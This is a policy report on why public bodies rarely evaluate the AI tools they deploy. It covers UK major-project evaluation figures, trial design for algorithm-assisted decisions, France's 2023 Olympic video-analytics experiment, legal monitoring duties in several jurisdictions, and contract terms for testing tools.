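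The latest figures, from the Evaluation Task Force's *Government Major Projects Evaluation Review* (2025), show that 63% of 227 projects had some kind of evaluation plan and 34% had a robust one. The projects with robust plans made up 45% of the total cost. The improvement since 2019 is probably smaller than the jump from 8% to 45% of spending suggests, because the newer review accepted theory-based methods, which the older one did not count.

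Computer projects did worse than average. Of the 26 in the review, 18 had an evaluation plan and only six had a robust one, whereas 68% of infrastructure projects did. These figures count plans, so the share of projects with a finished study could be much lower.

The next full review is due by March 2028, and comparing it with this one will require care. NISTA, the authority that oversees major projects, reports that the government cut its central portfolio from 189 projects to about 80 in April 2026 (NISTA, 2026). More expensive projects tend to have better plans, so if mainly cheaper ones left, the share with robust plans will rise even if no plan has improved.

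Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, looked for trials in every field that compared people's decisions with and without an algorithm's help. They found 274 published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 68 took place in real settings, and the rest used laboratory tasks or invented cases.

Medicine accounted for 149 of the trials and abstract tasks for another 62. The other 63 were spread across eight fields, one of which combines public administration and social services. If a quarter of those 63 took place in real settings, the same share as in the whole set, the eight fields had about 16 real-world trials in total. By comparison, the US federal government alone lists 3,611 uses of AI.

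The count is approximate. An AI tool did the search and screening, and Wang then removed 43 of the 289 papers it had accepted. Nobody describes a similar check on the papers it rejected, so the true number could be higher. The count also leaves out tools that write text, such as note-takers, and quasi-experimental studies like those in Wisconsin and Allegheny County. In 21 of the 274 studies, people did each task first without help and then with it, so those studies weren't randomised.

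Even when a public body evaluates a pilot, others may not hear about it. *Do we need a 'What Works Centre' for public sector AI?* (Parker, 2025) quotes the UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which found "no systematic mechanism" for sharing lessons from pilots across government. The committee asked the science department to set one up. The department has since pushed back most of its deadlines for the committee's AI recommendations to autumn 2026 or later, according to a summary of the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026).

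### Practical obstacles

A missing baseline is usually a result of not planning a follow-up study, so it can't be the main reason nobody planned one, though officials often cite it. Old case logs can often replace the baseline. The Evaluation Task Force did find good evidence for the officials' explanation. In interviews, project teams said they had started planning too late to find data sources, arrange permission to use them or collect anything new.

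Rolling out a system to everyone at once, as in Allegheny County, makes it harder to evaluate because it leaves no comparison group. This explains fewer of the missing evaluations than one might expect, because large rollouts seldom go to plan. English hospitals, for example, started using AI for chest X-rays at very different times, but nobody randomised the order.

A third explanation is that AI systems change too fast to study. A supplier may replace the model halfway through a trial, so the result combines data from two versions. The evaluator can report results for each version separately, but each result then rests on fewer cases. Under UK government guidance on evaluating AI, evaluators should also be clear about what they can learn at each stage. A first stage might show only whether staff act on the tool's advice. A new version is less likely to overturn that finding than an estimate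 of the exact effect on waiting times.

Staff change as well, even when the software doesn't. Wang and Baiocchi divide a tool's effect into two parts:

> effect after long use = effect on first use + effect of getting used to it

A trial that randomises case by case can get a tool's total effect wrong. Suppose caseworkers must decide whether each claim is urgent, and a tool's recommendation is right 80% of the time. At first, seeing the recommendation makes them 10 percentage points more likely to decide as it recommends. After months of seeing it on every claim, habit adds another 20 points.

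When following the tool changes a decision, it corrects an error in 80% of cases and introduces one in 20%, so each extra percentage point of agreement adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 percentage points of accuracy.

- True effect after long use: 0.6 × (10 + 20) = 18 points
- Estimate from a trial that shows the recommendation on half of the claims: 0.6 × (10 + 10) = 12 points

The trial understates the effect by a third because caseworkers who see the tool half the time form only half as strong a habit of relying on it. This example assumes that the tool's mistakes are no more common on claims where people defer to it than on other claims. If they are more common there, the habit could make decisions worse.

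Wang and Baiocchi instead propose randomly assigning staff to always have the tool, never have it, start using it at different dates or stop using it at different dates. Those who stop show what happens when people used to a tool lose it, which a public body needs to know before it cancels a contract. The design needs more staff than a simple two-group trial to estimate the overall effect equally well. Constant change is a reason to design studies differently, but most researchers haven't yet done so. Only 51 of the 274 trials looked at how effects change with use.

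Suppliers can also withhold data, and a public body that has outsourced the work may be unable to check its own tool, as with the Dutch passport photo algorithm. But public bodies normally have their own records of the outcomes that matter most, such as waiting times, payments and appeals. An evaluator can therefore usually find out whether a tool fails, even if the supplier withholds the information needed to explain why.

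The AI industry also shapes much of what researchers study and how they present the results, according to *Measuring up*, an article on AI and productivity (Parker, 2026). Pilots are rarely followed up, so little is known about longer-term effects. A supplier has good reason to pay for a three-month study of time saved, but little reason to pay for a two-year study of whether the public got a better service.

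### Who wants to know?

The official who approved a system has often left by the time anyone could measure its effects. There is little direct evidence on how much this turnover discourages follow-up evaluations, but the timescales make it plausible that it does. NISTA reports that major computer projects take 10.7 years on average, long enough for at least two British general elections. A new minister gains little from learning that a predecessor's project failed, and a new manager may not know what the old one promised.

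The government has tried to make evaluation part of the job for officials in charge of major projects by including the requirement in their appointment letters, according to the Evaluation Task Force's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026). NISTA has also promised that, before leaving the central portfolio, every project will have a review that considers how to keep tracking its benefits. Of the 42 projects that left in the latest year, 26 reported that they had delivered their objectives. After a project leaves, its department remains responsible for making sure it delivers.

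There is better evidence that bad news is politically damaging. The Morning Star quotes the Public Accounts Committee as finding that ministers have the final say on whether to publish evaluations and that some parts of government are reluctant to publish them. For example, the Department for Work and Pensions at first kept a fairness analysis private.

*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes a 2019–2020 audit of a Latin American country's model for spotting children at risk. The model combined 280 variables from seven official sources, with data on 3.9 million children. The government presented the score as a measure of a child's vulnerability, but the model predicted how close the child was to a particular official intervention. The researchers also found systematic disparities between groups. The report was never published, and confidentiality terms still prevent the researchers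 from naming the country.

Because of cases like this, counting only published studies understates how many are done. Published studies also probably report better results on average than the full set, since an office is more likely to release good results.

A public scandal can stop projects without any evaluation. After pupils protested against the algorithm that set their exam grades in 2020, public servants shelved other AI projects, according to Civil Service World's *Some frontline professionals reluctant to use AI tools, research finds*. Officials may reasonably fear that one bad result will end a programme. But the episode also supports checking early, in private settings where mistakes can't hurt anyone, because the public found out about the exam algorithm only after it had done harm.

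Researchers also have reasons not to do follow-up evaluations. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) argues that if academic papers earn credit simply for putting a model into use, researchers have an incentive to "toss ML models over the fence" and leave. The paper calls for reports of deployments to meet the standards of causal research.

The best-supported explanation is that officials face no consequences for skipping follow-up evaluations. British bodies face no stated penalty for failing to publish a transparency record, and most NHS software has no complete safety case despite two mandatory standards. In the National Audit Office survey, seven of 16 departmental chief analysts said a lack of pressure and demand from senior policy colleagues was a barrier to using evaluation evidence. Only four departments could readily say how much they spent on evaluation. Some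 project teams told the Evaluation Task Force's researchers that senior staff saw evaluation as a "luxury".

More projects had robust evaluation plans after somebody did ask for them, which supports this explanation. In 2023, the first phase of the review found robust plans at 22% of major projects. Senior Treasury officials and their colleagues then wrote to the people in charge of the others and set deadlines. By the end of 2024, 34% of major projects had robust plans. Moore (2025), presenting the results for the Evaluation Task Force, concluded that the review had partly driven the improvement.

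That conclusion is plausible, though the figures somewhat exaggerate the effect. The second phase covered only new projects and those that had failed the first time, so a project that had already passed couldn't lose its rating. The reviewers also gave some teams advice. In addition, it is easier to get a plan than a study by sending a letter from the Treasury.

Infrastructure and computer projects face the same rules, so the rules alone don't explain the gap between them. The review's interim report, published as an *Annex*, attributes it to a stronger emphasis on evaluation in the departments that build infrastructure. Those departments have been forecasting traffic and then counting it for decades.

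### When a study isn't worth the money

Officials are sometimes right to skip an evaluation. A good one can cost more than a small tool, and its only financial return may be the money saved by stopping something that doesn't work. A rough estimate of that return is:

> expected saving = chance the system doesn't work × chance the study detects this × spending that can still be stopped

In a hypothetical £20 million rollout, there is a 30% chance that the system doesn't work and an 80% chance that a £1 million evaluation would detect this. If all the spending can still be stopped, the expected saving is 0.3 × 0.8 × £20 million = £4.8 million. If half the money has already been spent, it is £2.4 million.

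These figures assume that officials always act on a bad result. The last column below assumes that they do so only half the time.

| Spending that can still be stopped | Expected saving | Gain after paying for the study | Gain if officials act half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 million | £4.8 million | £3.8 million | £1.4 million |
| £10 million | £2.4 million | £1.4 million | £0.2 million |
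| £4 million | £0.96 million | −£0.04 million | −£0.52 million |

A study can also lead officials to drop a system that works. Suppose the system has a 70% chance of working, a working system would bring £10 million more in benefits than it costs, and the study has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a working system. The expected loss is then 0.7 × 0.05 × £10 million = £0.35 million, which is small beside the £4.8 million. If officials act on bad results only half the time, the expected loss halves to about £0.18 million, but that would still cancel most of the £0.2 million in the second row.

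However, the estimate counts only the money saved by stopping a system. It leaves out harm to the public that a study might prevent, improvements to a system that partly works, and lessons for other bodies. For a tool that can freeze someone's benefits, preventing harm could be worth far more than the licence fee.

The hardship office's triage tool costs £60,000 a year, or £300,000 over five years. With the same 30% and 80%, a study done at the start would save £72,000 on average, so the office shouldn't spend £100,000 on one. But if 50 offices buy the same tool, they spend £15 million between them, and the expected saving is £3.6 million, so one shared trial would easily pay for itself. The objection about small tools is therefore strongest for a tool that only one office uses, and weak for a product sold to councils across the country.

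A single office can also compare its monthly waiting times with those of its neighbours, which is cheaper than a trial and might take an analyst a week. The comparison can't detect a small effect, but it might show that the wait hasn't fallen at all.

### France's experiment with an end date

France required an evaluation in the law that allowed a new use of AI. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics let the authorities experiment until 31 March 2025 with software that spotted certain events in security camera images as they happened.

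*Rapport d'information* (Dumont and de La Gontrie, 2025), a report for the French Senate, sets out the conditions for using the software. The police, fire services and the security staff of the SNCF railway and the RATP, which runs the Paris metro, could use it only to protect sporting, recreational or cultural events at particular risk. The law banned facial recognition and any other use of biometrics. An alert could not by itself lead to a prosecution or a decision about a person. The prefect, the state's local representative, had to approve each use, one month at a time.

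A decree listed eight events the software could look for, such as a fire or an abandoned bag. It also assigned the evaluation to a committee with an independent chair, which had to report to parliament. The committee was not wholly independent of the services that used the software, because they took part alongside members of parliament and outside experts.

The Paris police, the SNCF, the RATP and the city of Cannes used the software 47 times, at about 30 events and 70 places, with roughly 800 cameras, at a total cost of about €0.9 million. The Comité d’évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images* (2025) separately assesses how well the software detected each kind of event and how useful the alerts were.

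| Event | Detection | Usefulness to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Someone enters a forbidden area | Generally satisfactory | Clearest benefit |
| Someone moves against the permitted direction | Generally satisfactory | Clearest benefit |
| A crowd becomes too dense | Generally satisfactory | Limited so far |
| A crowd moves suddenly | Uncertain, with very few alerts | Limited so far |
| An object is left behind | Uneven | Limited so far |
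| Someone carries a weapon | Uneven, and tested only in Cannes | – |
| A fire starts | Very unsatisfactory | Very uncertain |
| Someone falls and stays on the ground | Very unsatisfactory | Very uncertain |

The row on dense crowds shows that accurate output can change little. The software could usually tell when too many people had gathered, but the committee found that the alerts had limited practical value. One likely reason is that the Olympics had already brought an exceptional number of police onto the streets. The alerts might be more useful on an ordinary weekend.

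Alerts led to only eight interventions on the ground, one by the Paris police and seven by the SNCF. The whole cost comes to about €112,000 per intervention. Dumont and de La Gontrie object that interventions can't be the only measure, because an alert can also help an operator rule out a danger. That is fair, and it makes a good record of what operators did after each alert more important.

Several things limited what anyone could learn. The interior ministry chose the software, so users could not compare products. Three of the four users had the same company's system, and only Cannes had a different one. The Olympic deployment lasted 29 days, but most others lasted two or three days at most, which left little time to set up the cameras properly. The committee also found it hard to count the events the software missed, the same problem that affects London's facial recognition cameras.

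If staff had run a staged test by leaving 100 bags in stations and the software had detected 60, the committee could have estimated the true detection rate at roughly 50% to 70%. The users could also have switched alerts on and off on random days to find out whether they made a difference, as the English hospitals in the LungIMPACT trial did.

The committee concluded that the experiment, as designed and carried out, did not infringe civil liberties. The one procedural failure it found was that the Paris police published the order authorising the first Olympic use five days after that use had started. The committee left politicians to decide whether to end, extend or keep the system.

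All four users wanted to keep the software or at least continue the trial. Dumont and de La Gontrie found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. They recommended a longer experiment with stronger safeguards, better information for the public and clearer terms for the evaluation.

Parliament then tried to extend the experiment to 2027 through a law on transport security. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck out the extension because it had too little to do with the original bill. By then the old permission had expired. The government put a new version, running to the end of 2027, into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. The Senate passed that bill in June 2025, but the enacted text may have a different end date or conditions.

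The end date helped by forcing the committee to report by a fixed time and by requiring supporters to pass a new law to keep the system running. But the committee reported in January 2025, barely two months before the permission ran out. Setting the evaluation deadline six months before the end date would have given parliament time to debate the findings. It would also have shortened an already brief trial, so the law would have needed a later end date.

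An end date alone can't produce good evidence. A minister who expects an extension may not mind unclear results, since they can be used to argue for more time. A stricter law would state in advance which results would end the experiment, such as a detection rate below 70% for abandoned objects.

### Legal duties to check

Most public bodies have no law of this kind. Several governments do require some checking after launch, but only some of them require anyone to measure what changed for the public.

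| Rule | Duty after launch | Who enforces it | Must outcomes be published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK requirement for major projects | Carry out a robust evaluation and log it in a public registry | The Treasury, through spending approval, while NISTA tracks compliance | Teams must upload findings once these are published |
| France's 2023 Olympics law | Evaluate the experiment before it ends | Parliament, which must pass a law to extend it | Yes, in a report to parliament |
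| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Monitor outcomes and report on effectiveness | The Treasury Board | Yes, but without any required comparison |
| US rules for high-impact AI | Monitor performance and harmful effects | Each agency's chief AI officer, with White House budget officials overseeing | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Suppliers collect performance data, and users monitor the system | National market surveillance authorities | No |

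The British duty comes closest to requiring a follow-up evaluation in this report's sense. Major projects must also publish their business cases, including their evaluation plans, so outsiders can compare the plan with the eventual study. The duty is weakest on publication, because a project can't upload findings that a minister has decided not to release. Most AI tools are also far too small to count as major projects, and the number of projects under central scrutiny has been cut from 189 to about 80.

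Unlike the other AI rules, Canada's directive requires federal departments to publish information on how effectively and efficiently an automated system meets its programme's objectives. A department could comply by reporting that it now handles applications in 20 days, without showing how long they would have taken if it had not used the system. Even so, the requirement gives outsiders a specific document to ask for. If a department breaks the rules, the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, can use any of the measures available under Canada's financial administration law.

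The White House budget office issued the current US rules on federal agencies' use of AI in April 2025. The rules classify AI as high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to test their high-impact systems, write impact assessments that include the expected benefit, and set up continuing monitoring. They must stop using any system that doesn't comply, a much stronger penalty than most governments have. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement, and the agency only has to publish a summary of the waiver. The rules don't require agencies to publish whether a system delivered its expected benefit.

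The EU AI Act makes suppliers responsible for most of the monitoring. They must collect data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life and check that it still meets the law's requirements. Public bodies that use the system must monitor it and tell the supplier about risks. This monitoring should reveal a doubled error rate, but it may not reveal that an accurate model has left waiting times unchanged.

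The act originally applied those duties from August 2026 to uses such as deciding who gets welfare benefits. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The original act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into line, so a system bought before the rules apply could run for years without having to meet them.

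### Writing the check into the contract

Even without a law, a public body can settle many of the same points with its supplier before signing the contract, when it has the most bargaining power. The hardship office could negotiate the right to receive each claim's score and the version of the model that produced it, to switch the tool off for some claims or weeks, and to publish the results.

The most valuable contract term may be the right to cancel early. Suppose the office signs for three years and plans a £15,000 study in the first. The tool costs £60,000 a year, of which £40,000 is the licence and £20,000 is training and staff time. If the office can cancel after a year, it can still avoid £120,000 of spending, and the study's expected saving is 0.3 × 0.8 × £120,000 = £28,800, well above the cost of the study. If it must pay for the licence for all three years, it can avoid only £40,000,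 and the expected saving falls to £9,600, which is less than the study costs.

Some buyers go further and tie payment to results. The office could hold back £10,000 of the yearly licence fee unless urgent claimants' waits fall by at least two days more than in neighbouring offices. But the measured gain will differ from the real one by chance. If the estimate has a standard error of one day, the supplier's chances of receiving the £10,000 are as follows:

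| True effect of the tool | Chance that the supplier gets the £10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| 1 day | 16% |
| 2 days | 50% |
| 3 days | 84% |

A supplier that delivers exactly what it promised loses the money half the time and will probably raise its price to cover the risk. Paying £5,000 for each day of measured improvement, up to two days, makes the result depend less on chance, though a larger comparison group helps more.

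Payment by results also gives the supplier a reason to game the measure. For example, it could lower the tool's threshold for marking claims as urgent, which might shorten the average wait for urgent claimants but lengthen it for everyone else. The contract should therefore include a limit on harm, and someone other than the supplier should do the measuring. The supplier also can't control the slow bank check that holds up half the claims caseworkers open early, so it may fairly refuse to bear that risk unless the office agrees to fix the check.

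### Closing a tool without measuring it

Public bodies also stop using AI for reasons unrelated to any evaluation. In May 2026, Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* reported that the science department had closed four AI tools. Redbox summarised documents for officials and Parlex searched parliamentary debates. Caddy helped advisers at the charity Citizens Advice, and Medguard supported pharmacists. The government had launched them 16 months earlier.

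The minister, Ian Murray, said the pilots "successfully showed how AI can improve workplace efficiency", but that newer, widely available products had overtaken several of them. The department wanted its experts to work on replacing old computer systems and on problems in areas such as social housing. It kept two tools it judged to have more public impact: Extract, which digitises old planning documents, and Consult, which analyses consultation responses.

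These may well be good reasons. A government shouldn't keep paying to develop a tool if it can buy a better one, and a long study of Redbox would have saved little further spending. But the explanation includes no results for any of the four, so it doesn't show whether they delivered the efficiency the minister credited them with. Amsterdam, by contrast, stopped Smart Check after a pilot that compared the model's behaviour with what the city had promised.

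Murray said the department would share its findings on the AI Knowledge Hub, a public website. An outsider could look there first, then use freedom of information law to request any missing findings and the original estimates of time saved. The Department for Business and Trade's published evaluation of its own Redbox trial would also be a useful starting point. Officials who used Redbox may since have switched to a commercial assistant, and the claim that the new assistant saves them time needs a separate test.
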